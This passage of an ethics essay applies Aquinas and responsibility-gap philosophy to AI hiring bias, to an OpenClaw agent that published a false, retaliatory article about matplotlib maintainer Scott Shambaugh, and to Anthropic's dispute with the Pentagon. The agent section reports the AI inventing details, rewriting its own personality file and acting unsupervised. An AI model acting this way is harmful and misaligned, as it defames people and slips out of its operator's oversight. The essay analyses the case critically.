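In his question on restitution, Aquinas considers a man who prevents someone else from obtaining a prebend, a paid church post. If he acted to secure it for a worthier candidate, he owes nothing. If he acted from hatred, and advised against a worthy candidate before anyone had received the post, he owes some compensation, but less than the post was worth, because the candidate never held it and might have missed it for many other reasons. Lin similarly separated the injury of competing on unequal terms from the loss of a job. The comparison is imperfect because Aquinas's adviser wants to harm the candidate, whereas Workday, if its software is biased, would be giving bad advice without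 knowing it.

A defender of the cooperation doctrine could reply that an innocent employer may not stay innocent. Suppose the employer in the invented example sees its own table and carries on without asking why older applicants do so badly. On Grisez's account, it still doesn't intend to exclude them, since its plans would have worked as well with equal rates. But it now knowingly accepts an unfair side effect, and doing so without a good reason is wrong. The employer is then the principal wrongdoer, and a vendor that knows about the table and continues the service is its helper.

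The vendor's help would be material, because there is no bad intention for it to share, and close, because the vendor runs the software that does the sorting. Fast screening benefits a firm with thousands of applications, and human recruiters have biases too, but neither point can justify keeping a biased version when a fairer one would work equally well. At the last stage of a disparate-impact case, plaintiffs have to show that such an alternative exists.

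The roles could also be reversed, because a vendor may know more than its customers. An employer that interviews 15 people a year will probably never notice a pattern, while the vendor could compare hundreds of employers. A vendor that kept selling a tool after its own tests revealed bias would be the principal wrongdoer, and employers who relied on its assurances would be like the shopkeeper who does not know what the ladder is for. The public cannot tell whether Workday ever did this. In June 2026 a judge ruled that lawyer-client privilege protects its bias-testing data, as Law360 reports. The ruling does not imply that the results were bad, and the protection may encourage companies to test honestly, but it also makes it harder for applicants to learn what the company knew.

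Perhaps neither side knew because neither had counted. Aquinas held that ignorance does not excuse people who choose it, and that neglecting to learn what one ought to know is itself a fault. Not recording ages can be innocent, since a recruiter who never sees an age cannot discriminate by it directly. The Justice Department's opinion also gives employers a reason not to examine results by race, because it treats decisions made in response to such results as discrimination.

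But an employer can measure its results without letting anyone's age or race influence a decision. An outside auditor could estimate ages from graduation years, which is how Lin suggested finding the people entitled to join the age group. A large employer that receives thousands of applications and never commissions such a check would have little excuse if its software turned out to be biased, though a small firm that relied on the vendor's assurances would have a much better one.

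## An AI agent's attack on a software volunteer: harm no one ordered and the responsibility gap

In February 2026 an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, published an article of about 1,100 words attacking a software volunteer by name. The person who ran the agent says nobody told it to. If that is true, the article was a malicious act that no person intended.

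### A rejected contribution

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. It is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Anyone can propose a change on GitHub, the website that hosts the project, and the maintainers decide whether to accept it. An account called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make the library run faster, and Shambaugh turned it down.

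Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, gives two reasons. The project accepts new code only if a human being takes part and understands it. The maintainers had also reserved this task for beginners, and Willison (2026) notes that it carried the label "Good first issue". Shambaugh had spent longer describing the task than it would have taken to do it, because the point was to let a new volunteer learn. (The maintainers later decided that the gain in speed was too fragile to be worth having anyway.)

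The agent replied with a blog post, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It had searched Shambaugh's past contributions for evidence of hypocrisy. In the post it claimed he had refused because he feared a machine could replace him, and it invented some details. The agent later posted an apology, but the blog post stayed online and the agent went on proposing changes to other projects.

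Shambaugh was unusually well prepared. He understood how such agents work, had already removed much of his personal information from the internet, and spent hours that day drafting a reply. Still, about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to the agent's article. The news site Ars Technica then reported the affair with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him, and had to withdraw the story.

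### What the operator had set up

Six days after the article appeared, someone claiming to be the agent's operator came forward anonymously. In the statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator calls the project a "social experiment". The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to a computer's tools and lets it work unattended. Its job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. When it reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

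The operator denies ordering the article or reading it in advance. One line of the statement says "I did tell it what to say", but the context suggests a missing "not". After the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it only to "act more professional".

OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions and not to "stand down" when it was right. The only real rule was not to be an "asshole" or leak private information. The file stated that "Everything else is fair game" and did not mention retaliation.

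A July 2026 version of OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* contains instructions for agents to be careful with anything public and to "ask before acting externally" when in doubt. The operator's file has no such lines. Perhaps the template did not yet include them in February, or the operator or the agent removed them. The operator may also have put some rules in a separate file, as OpenClaw's guide to writing personalities recommends.

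The agent could edit the file itself, because the template encourages agents to do so. According to a passage quoted on Hacker News, the operator could not say when the lines about standing down and free speech had entered the file, but suspected they came from the agent's time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no company could see everything the agent did.

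None of this is verified. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* refers to an "alleged" agent and notes that people had posed as AI on Moltbook. One reader of Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its instructions. Shambaugh found that the account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the article eight hours in. This is good evidence that a human did not type everything, but the operator could have sent an order at any point. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that there was no agent.

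If the operator ordered the article, we need no new theory to assign responsibility. The operator would be the principal wrongdoer, and the makers of the software would resemble the shopkeeper who sells ladders to everybody. A responsibility gap can arise only if the operator is telling the truth about not having ordered it.

### Whether the agent could answer for itself

Causing the article does not by itself make the agent blameworthy. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of responsibility: causing something, having a task or duty, being liable in law, and being morally responsible. It counts anything as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the result. By that test the agent caused the article, and so did the operator, the model and OpenClaw. Shambaugh also caused it by refusing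 the code, although he did nothing wrong.

On their view, an AI system can cause harm and have tasks, but it cannot have duties or deserve blame, because it cannot choose to act otherwise. That reason is open to dispute, since some philosophers think people cannot choose to act otherwise either. But others reach the same conclusion about AI systems because, they argue, such systems lack consciousness or understanding.

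A comment from the agent's own GitHub account defended the operator on the grounds that a boss can retrain or dismiss a subordinate, whereas an operator can do little more than add a note to an agent's instructions. This is wrong, because the operator could have switched the agent off or taken away its access to the blog. The agent's activity on GitHub eventually ended after Shambaugh asked for it to stop.

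### Matthias's argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He begins with the common view that people are responsible for what they do only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives.

These conditions are easy to apply to an ordinary machine. The manufacturer decides how the machine will behave and describes this in a manual, so an operator who follows the manual knows what to expect. The manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something else, and the operator is responsible if they ignore the manual.

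A learning machine upsets this arrangement because it draws its rules from experience instead of getting them from a programmer. In a neural network, these rules exist only as numbers that nobody can read as rules. Some machines go on learning after the sale, and a machine that learns by trial and error will sometimes make errors. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict what the machine will do. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold either responsible, since neither has enough knowledge or control. Society can give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some harms.

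*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about agents. It distinguishes the autonomy to choose a goal, which stays with the human, from the autonomy to choose the means, which the agent has. The operator of MJ Rathbun chose the goal of improving scientific software, and the agent chose to attack someone who stood in its way. The paper also cites Fraser and Suzor's (2025) argument that a party can fairly be held accountable only if it has knowledge and control at the same time. In the chain that produces an agent, as in the boiler case, different parties usually have the knowledge and the control.

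The operator's statement that they don't know why the agent wrote the article seems to support Matthias, but he had in mind the ignorance that arises because nobody can read a neural network's numbers. The operator could have read SOUL.md, a page of plain English, in a minute. They could also have read the blog, which they had asked for so that they could follow what the agent was doing without getting messages from it. The file and the blog would have shown that a program with a combative personality was publishing whatever it generated without supervision, though not what it would write next.

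### Sparrow's weapon and the soldiers who surrender

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have made clear that they want to surrender, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow asks who committed the war crime.

The programmers of an autonomous weapon may have warned the army that it could choose wrong targets, and the more it learns for itself, the less its choices can be attributed to them. The officer who deployed it did not choose the target either, and blaming the officer seems less fair the more autonomous the weapon is. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control everything they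 do but are not fully responsible themselves.

Sparrow argues that a just war requires somebody to be able to answer for each death, so armies should not use such weapons. This conclusion creates a difficulty for the idea of a responsibility gap. If it is wrong to send out a weapon whose killings nobody can answer for, then whoever sends it out deserves blame for at least that. Sparrow could reply that using a dangerous weapon is a much lesser wrong than massacring prisoners, and that blame for the first is not blame for the second. Similarly, the operator may be guilty of carelessness but not of the contempt for Shambaugh in the article.

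### Four gaps

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), argue that the debate treats several problems as one. In a culpability gap, the kind that worried Matthias, harm occurs and nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their actions to others because they do not understand the system they used. A public accountability gap is the equivalent in government, as when a welfare office cannot tell a claimant why its software stopped a payment. An active responsibility gap arises before any harm, when the people who design or use a system do not know their duties, or lack the ability or the will to carry them out.

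The operator's statement shows two of these gaps. Shambaugh was owed an explanation, and the operator had none to give. By writing "you respond, dont ask me", the operator also told the agent not to involve the only person in a position to stop it, which is close to a definition of an active responsibility gap. Neither proves a culpability gap. An active responsibility gap can be someone's fault, and this one largely was.

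Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing systems so that they respond to the reasons that matter to people, and so that somebody involved understands the system and accepts responsibility for what it does. Here, that might have required only that a person read each article before it went online.

### Knowing the kind of harm

People often know what kind of thing may happen without knowing exactly what will, though Matthias treats a machine's behaviour as either predictable or not. A man who lets his dog run loose in a playground can know that it may bite a child without knowing which one. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, in *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023), deny on similar grounds that there are responsibility gaps. They argue that if a machine's makers and regulators kept its risks to an acceptable level and it still does harm, no one is to blame, as with many accidents.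 If they did not, they deserve blame indirectly, for exposing people to the risk.

Courts reason in much the same way. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen had left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps in an Edinburgh street. While two boys were playing there, a lamp fell in and caused an explosion that badly burned one of them. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

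This answer depends on how broadly one describes the risk. The description must be more specific than "something may go wrong", or everyone who used any software would be to blame for whatever it did. A much narrower one fits this case. By February 2026 it was common knowledge that language models make up facts about real people. People in open-source software have also long written angry posts about project maintainers, and models learn from such posts. An operator who gives a program strong opinions, a blog and permission to answer critics as it pleases can foresee that it may publish something false and insulting about one of them. Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack of this kind, so the operator had less warning than anyone who does the same today, but the danger was not hard to imagine.

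Hindriks and Veluwenkamp are right that harm without blame is not in itself a gap, since nobody looks for a culprit when lightning strikes a barn. The matplotlib case is harder for their view than a car crash, because the article took the form of an insult. Shambaugh could resent the operator's carelessness, but that is a smaller offence than setting out to ruin a stranger's reputation, and the rest of his resentment would have no proper object. Part of Matthias's gap therefore remains, because the operator is to blame, but less than someone who had attacked Shambaugh on purpose would be.

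### Protesting to a machine

Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), treats responsibility as a flexible set of practices, including asking for reasons, protesting and correcting, rather than a fixed quantity that must be assigned to somebody. He thinks people can direct some of these practices at machines as well as at their makers and users.

Shambaugh did something like this when he replied to the agent, mostly so that other agents reading the page later would learn how to behave. The agent then posted an apology. Such a correction can be useful, because what an agent reads can change what it does. But the apology did not remove the article, and there is no reason to think that the agent regretted anything. If Tigard means only that people can treat a machine as though it were responsible in order to improve it, he is right, but this would not give Shambaugh what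 he is owed.

Singhal (2026) argues in *The Conscience Fallacy* that it is dangerous to focus on the machine at all. Saying that a model "went rogue" hides the people who supplied its data, ranked its answers and wrote its principles. Singhal calls this the reverse of the moral crumple zone, because the blame falls on the machine instead of the people behind it. In the matplotlib case, headlines about an angry AI drew attention away from the operator.

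But tracing a model's judgement back to everyone who shaped it could also spread responsibility so thin that nobody feels it. People who wrote bad-tempered forum posts helped to make the article possible, but they are as remote from it as the woodcutter is from a burglary. Singhal's standard avoids this problem because it holds people accountable according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. The operator had a good deal of all three, while the forum writers had none.

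### Taking responsibility, and being glad of a gap

Even if nobody deserves blame for a harm, somebody might volunteer to take responsibility for it. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a senior officer could agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Maximilian Kiener, in *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), rejects this because people cannot come to deserve punishment merely by offering themselves for it. But he argues that they can make themselves answerable, before or after the harm, and then owe the victim a response even if they were not at fault.

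This describes fairly well what an operator can do for a victim. Shambaugh asked whoever ran the agent to contact him, anonymously if they liked, so that he could learn which model it used and what its instructions were. He did not ask for punishment. The operator eventually supplied the instructions, with what Shambaugh calls a half-hearted apology, but did not explain why the agent had stayed online for six days. It is hard to put further questions to someone anonymous. Kiener's solution also depends on people volunteering, and those with the most to answer for have the least reason to. A rule that named a responsible person in advance would be more dependable. GitHub's *Terms of Service*, in the version in force since April 2026, make the human owner of an automated account "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions".

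John Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, such as which of two patients should get the last ventilator, and the people who make them may carry the guilt for years. Danaher thinks that letting a machine choose would spare them this, a real benefit if people are willing to accept that nobody is responsible for the choice. Somebody still has to write the machine's criteria, though setting a general rule may be easier to live with than choosing between two patients. The argument doesn't help the operator, because neither declining a piece of code nor insulting Shambaugh was a tragic choice.

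### The hunter who did not look

In the *Summa theologiae* (II-II, question 64, article 8), Aquinas asks whether someone who kills by chance is guilty of homicide. His basic answer is no, because every sin is voluntary and what happens by chance lies outside a person's intention. But he adds that an unintended result can be indirectly voluntary when a person fails to remove something that leads to a death and ought to have removed it.

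For Aquinas, a person can be guilty of a death they did not intend in two ways. They may be doing something unlawful that they should have avoided anyway, or something lawful without enough care. His example is Lamech in the Book of Genesis, whom tradition described as killing a man he had mistaken for a wild animal. Hunting was lawful, but Lamech did not take enough care to check that he was not shooting at a person. Someone who does a lawful thing with due care and still causes a death is not guilty of it.

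Later moralists described such results as willed in their cause. A person who drives home drunk and hits a cyclist willed the drinking but not the collision. The usual conditions for responsibility are that the person foresaw the bad result at least vaguely, could have avoided the act or omission that led to it, and had a duty to do so. Like Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's account, this doctrine makes people responsible for exposing others to a danger, even if they could not predict its exact outcome.

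Unlike Liguori's test, it does not require a principal wrongdoer, so it can apply to the boiler company's manager who read the logs and left the chatbot running.

Another passage in Aquinas seems to favour the operator. It holds that unforeseen consequences make an act worse if they usually follow from acts of that kind, but not if they follow only by accident and rarely (I-II, question 20, article 5). Most agents never attack anybody, so the agent's article might count as a rare accident. That is a reasonable excuse for an operator who took precautions, but a poor one for an operator who took none, because Lamech's mistake was presumably rare too.

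An attack that is unlikely for any one operator's agent can be almost certain across all the agents a supplier provides. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200,000 agents are running and that one in 50,000 publishes an attack like this in a given month. Each operator can reasonably believe that their own agent will not do it, but the supplier should expect about four attacks a month, with a less than 2% chance of a month without any. The supplier therefore needs a good reason for accepting these attacks and must take whatever precautions are practical.

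### The limp and the leg

Medieval theologians also had to explain how a maker could be blameless for what its creature does, because they believed that God created human beings and sustained all their actions, including their sins. Aquinas compared a sin to a limp. The power to move causes the walking, but the crookedness comes from the bent leg. In the same way, God causes the action, but the fault in it comes from the human will. Durandus of Saint-Pourçain, a Dominican of the next generation, thought that God gives creatures their powers and keeps them in existence but does not act directly in each thing they do.

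A company that runs a model on its own computers takes part in every answer, much as God, for Aquinas, takes part in every act. A company that publishes a model's weights is more like Durandus's God, who supplies the powers and leaves their use to others.

But the theologians excused God by pointing to a free human will in which the fault began. If Porter and colleagues are right, a model has no such will, and its makers also shaped the leg. The comparison makes it harder for a developer to blame the model. Aquinas adds that a pilot who stops steering causes a shipwreck only if he was able and bound to steer. He held that God is not bound to prevent every sin, but developers and operators cannot claim the same freedom. How much they are bound to prevent depends on what they can see and control.

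### Operator, agent-software author and model developer

On the operator's own account, the article meets all the conditions for harm willed in its cause. The operator could vaguely foresee it, could have avoided it by approving posts before publication, and had a duty to do so because the agent was dealing with people who had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Up to publication, the operator is to blame for carelessness, not malice.

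The operator's responsibility is greater after the agent reported the reactions. By then the operator knew that something had gone wrong and could find the article on the agent's blog, so leaving it online for days was no longer a matter of chance. In the same way, xAI could no longer plead ignorance after the warnings about Grok. Shambaugh suspects that the operator was too interested in the experiment to stop it. If so, the operator let the injury to a stranger continue out of curiosity, which is not a proportionate reason.

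In the question on restitution, Aquinas says that someone who has damaged another's good name with an untruth must restore it by admitting the untruth. The operator did not write the untruths but could have corrected them, and owed Shambaugh at least a correction wherever the article appeared. The agent's apology does not fulfill the operator's obligation.

An American court could probably decide a defamation claim by Shambaugh without settling whether there is a responsibility gap. A private person usually has to prove a damaging false statement of fact and at least negligence by whoever published it. The guesses about Shambaugh's insecurity would probably count as opinion, but some of the invented details might not. A court could treat the article as the operator's own publication, much as the Canadian tribunal treated the chatbot's answer as Air Canada's. Vicarious liability would not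 fit, since it makes someone answer for another person's wrong, and software is not a person. Shambaugh's practical obstacle would be finding the defendant. Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh wrote that whoever deploys an agent is responsible in theory, but in practice nobody can find out whose computer it runs on.

OpenClaw's developers bear a smaller share of the responsibility. Peter Steinberger and a group of volunteers built it, and a non-profit foundation now develops it, according to the project's GitHub page. They did not know about this agent and could not stop it, but they did warn users in general terms. OpenClaw's *Security* calls the software "both a product and an experiment", says that no setup is perfectly secure, and advises people to begin with the least access that works.

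The most doubtful decision OpenClaw's developers made was to let agents rewrite their own personalities. The template asks an agent to tell the user when it changes the file, but the agent may not follow that instruction. Willison quotes a user who had told an OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting and had to run to a computer to stop it from deleting email. A lock in the program that kept an agent from publishing anything about a named person until its operator approved would be a much better safeguard than an instruction. Such a lock would make the software less attractive, since people want agents that work unattended, and users could remove it because the code is open. But the operator of MJ Rathbun does not sound like someone who would have taken the trouble to remove it, and a safe default protects people mainly from operators who would not bother to change it.

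The OpenClaw template has since changed, though the new version would not clearly have helped here. By November 2026 it no longer included the line about asking when in doubt, and it told agents to check before public actions "nobody asked for". MJ Rathbun's operator had asked for frequent blog posts and had told the agent to answer comments as it wished, so an agent with those instructions could take an article about Shambaugh to be what its operator had asked for.

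The model's developer is the hardest to judge, because it is unclear which of the operator's several models wrote the article. According to Shambaugh, ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such a piece when asked on their websites. If a model from OpenAI or Anthropic wrote it through OpenClaw, that would suggest that its safeguards worked in a chat window but failed when it acted as an agent. A developer that sells its models for use in agents ought to test for such failures. If the model had public weights, its developer answers only for the precautions it took before release, like the developer of a downloadable image model.

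In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) ask whether an agent should be a proxy that copies its user's attitude to risk or an off-the-shelf tool whose limits the developer sets. The distinction helps decide which limits developers should set and which they should leave to users. A proxy seems reasonable when the risk falls on the user, such as a gamble with the user's own money. But a risk to somebody else's reputation is not the user's to take, however bold the personality in the agent's file. The developer should set the limits there, for instance by training the model not to publish unchecked accusations against private people. A developer that neglected this would bear some blame for attacks of this kind in general, though much less than the operator bears for this one.

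## Anthropic's refusal of two military uses: deciding beforehand whether to supply a tool

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic had to decide whether to let the US military use its model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, as the military wanted. Anthropic would not agree to two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute was about what the company should permit in future, not about harm that Claude had already done.

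### Two exclusions and a deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Their terms had always ruled out the two uses in dispute, but by January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic cannot see what the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) asks Claude, and it cannot change or shut down a model it has delivered. It therefore had no technical means of enforcing these contractual exclusions.

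In the autumn of 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible.

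On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label no American company had received before, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the exclusions. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

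### Two courts and two definitions

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Department relied on two statutes. In California the case went to Rita Lin, the judge in the Workday lawsuit. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond first. The statute before her concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system or maliciously interfere with it, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would. She also noted that a day after Hegseth formally designated the company, one of his officials emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract.

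On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The 2018 law before that court is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had no hidden switch, but it shaped each new version of Claude through training, and the Department could not keep using old versions indefinitely. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

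The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, but it thought the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not in retaliation for its opinions. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The case was still open in November, and this designation remains in place.

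### The theologians' brief

In March, fourteen Catholic scholars supported Anthropic in a court brief (Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists, 2026). They signed as individuals and did not claim to speak for the Church.

The theologians' argument about weapons comes from the rules for conduct during a war in Catholic just war theory. Whoever uses force must judge whether it is proportionate to a legitimate military goal and must respect the immunity of noncombatants. The theologians hold that these judgements take practical wisdom, not "mere pattern matching", so a person has to make them each time. On this view, a weapon that selects and attacks targets without meaningful human oversight is unacceptable by definition, even if it is perfectly reliable, whereas Anthropic objects only that present systems are not reliable enough. Brian Patrick Green, one of the brief's main authors, told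 Crux that the Church and the company might therefore disagree at some point.

On surveillance, they argue that privacy protects human relationships, and that a government which treats private communication as a source of data treats people as objects. They also argue that mass surveillance conflicts with subsidiarity, the principle that the smallest and most local competent body should make a decision, because it gives a remote central authority the power to watch and judge everyone.

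The argument about weapons depends on how specific the human judgement must be. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to destroy any missile launcher it finds in an empty stretch of desert within the next hour. He has considered proportionality and civilians but has not seen each target. The theologians could answer that he has judged the plan but not the attack, since a family may drive into the area after the launch. This answer is strong in a town but weaker at sea. American policy is vague on the same point. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a 2018 government paper quoted by Crux calls "appropriate" a flexible term. *A Catholic Security Scholar’s Case for Responsible Military AI* (Albert, 2026) shows that not all Catholics who write about defence want to keep AI out of it.

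The privacy argument seems to support a broader conclusion than the theologians draw from it. If privacy follows from human dignity, it protects foreigners as much as Americans, but Anthropic's exclusion covers only Americans. Subsidiarity explains the narrower limit better, because it concerns how a country distributes power among its own institutions.

The brief never mentions formal or material cooperation, although one signatory, Julie Hanlon Rubio, has written about cooperation with evil. The omission makes sense, because the theologians wanted to show that the two uses are wrong and that a company may reasonably refuse them, not how much blame a company would deserve for agreeing.

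Charles Camosy, another of the main authors, comes closer to it in an interview, Catholic University's *Autonomous Weapons vs. Moral Agents*. He says that a Catholic hospital whose pharmacy dispenses contraceptive pills must make sure that patients use them for approved medical purposes. If a government contract required it to prescribe them as birth control, it should refuse. He concludes that producers and distributors have a continuing moral relationship to how people use their products. This is very like reasoning about material cooperation, though he does not use the term. But a hospital knows its patients and can ask what a prescription is for, whereas Anthropic cannot read the military's prompts. (Camosy has also taken part in activities that Anthropic organised, according to Catholic University.)

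Later in 2026 Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*. Camosy highlights its statement that AI "challenges the categories of Social Doctrine from within", and takes this to mean that the Church must develop its principles as well as apply them to new cases. The doctrine of cooperation seems a good candidate for such development, because the manualists built it around one helper and one wrongdoer. *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Scherz and Green (2025) and written by a research group that the Vatican convened, examines a related problem: how AI can weaken people's ability to act responsibly, for example by manipulating them or letting their skills decay.

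### A wrongdoer who may never appear

When Anthropic had to decide, there was no principal wrongdoer for it to help. At most, there might be one later, such as a commander who sends out a weapon that chooses its own victims or an official who orders the tracking of a whole population. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The military also says humans make the final decisions when it uses AI in the conflict with Iran, as Fox News reports in *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

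The theologians, Anthropic and the government also disagree about whether such a commander would do wrong. If the theologians are right, he does wrong even if every shot hits a soldier. If Anthropic is right, he is like Lamech, the hunter who did something lawful without enough care. If the government is right that a lawful use may also be a proper one, there is no wrong to cooperate in. Legality alone cannot settle this, because moralists have often judged lawful acts wrong. John Paul II, for example, told the German bishops to stop issuing the certificates even though they were legal.

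Suppose that at least one of the uses would be wrong. Anthropic was then like a shopkeeper whose customer says he has no plans to burgle anyone, but won't buy a ladder unless the shop crosses out its rule against burglary. Shops normally sell ladders without any such rule, and nobody thinks worse of them for it. But crossing the rule out at a customer's insistence comes close to "consent" on Aquinas's list, because the shopkeeper gives up an objection he had thought worth making.

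Even so, signing would have been material cooperation on both main readings. Anthropic's plans would have succeeded even if the Department had never built an autonomous weapon, and supplying a general model makes sense apart from the wrongdoing. This might change if the Department asked the company to train a version of Claude to pick human targets without supervision. Anthropic's engineers would then have to aim at making the weapon work, like the administrators who must ensure that sterilisations are done properly.

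### Closeness and reasons

A company that supplies a general model is usually several steps away from any killing. Contractors build the model into their own systems, and an officer reads its output and decides what to do. In an autonomous weapon, no officer makes that decision. The model chooses the target directly before the attack, and its choice depends partly on how the developer trained it. The Department would still operate the weapon, so the developer's help would be mediate, but far more proximate than help with an intelligence summary.

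Anthropic can decline to supply the next version of Claude, but it cannot recall the one it has delivered and will probably never learn of a particular misuse. Like a developer that publishes its model's weights, it therefore has to weigh the dangers it can foresee before it supplies the model. An exclusion that it cannot enforce is a weak precaution, but it has some value because officials who broke it would be breaking a contract.

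The company had serious reasons to agree. Claude might save soldiers' lives, a $200 million agreement was at stake, and refusal put much of its other business at risk. But it was offering the military everything except the two uses, so national defence was a reason to agree only to the extent that defence needed those two. The Pentagon says it does not intend either use. That makes signing less likely to lead to harm, which weakens the case for refusing, but it also means the military would lose little by accepting the exclusions, at least for now.

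### If another company will supply it

Hegseth had said that the Department had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon around the time of the break. If the military will get its autonomous weapons anyway, Anthropic's refusal may protect nobody.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical weapons, which he opposes. If he turns it down, it will go to a man who will pursue the research with more zeal. If only the consequences count, George should take the job. Williams objected that this reasoning ignores the difference between what George does and what other people do.

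Under the doctrine of cooperation, that difference matters but isn't decisive. If George's help would be formal, it doesn't matter who else would do the work. If his help would be material, Grisez allows him to consider whether refusing would change anything. The fact that someone else would do the work removes one of the reasons against George doing it, but it isn't a good that his work achieves, so he needs some other reason for doing it.

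Refusing could sometimes make things worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that the military plans 1,000 autonomous strikes, and that Claude would choose a wrong target in 3% of them and a rival's model in 4%. If the military switches suppliers and changes nothing else, wrong strikes rise from 30 to 40. The refusal reduces harm only if it also leads the military to cut its autonomous strikes by more than a quarter, because 750 strikes at 4% would still include 30 wrong ones.

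Nobody knows whether the real figures would favour refusal. A refusal can delay a programme or encourage other suppliers to set limits, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on Anthropic's side, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in a message to staff. If he was right, the Department replaced Anthropic with a supplier whose limits meant little. This calculation doesn't matter to the theologians, because they object to every strike that no person has judged.

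### The military work Anthropic accepts

Anthropic was willing to do other military work. It allowed offensive cyber operations, and press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court linked Claude to the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. If a war is just and the soldiers fight it justly, there is no wrong to cooperate in. But a company whose model helped to plan an unjust operation has cooperated materially, usually at some distance from the wrongful act.

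A supplier can rarely judge each operation, because most of the relevant facts are secret. Catholic writers on war faced a similar problem with soldiers. Francisco de Vitoria, a sixteenth-century Dominican, thought that subjects could follow their ruler into a war whose justice they doubted, but not into one they were sure was unjust. By the same reasoning, a company could supply a government in good faith without auditing every mission, but could not carry on after learning that a particular mission was plainly wrong.

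Excluding kinds of use rather than particular operations fits this rule fairly well, because a company can judge beforehand what its model does badly without knowing any secrets. Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations, but an Anthropic executive did question a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad. A moralist would probably think it right to ask. The Department treated the question as evidence that the company might disable its software, although Amodei had told officials that he did not object to this use.

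### The government's case

The government's strongest argument is that elected officials should decide about defence. Voters can remove a president who fights a war badly and Congress can ban a weapon, but the public did not elect Anthropic's directors. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the Department and not to private companies.

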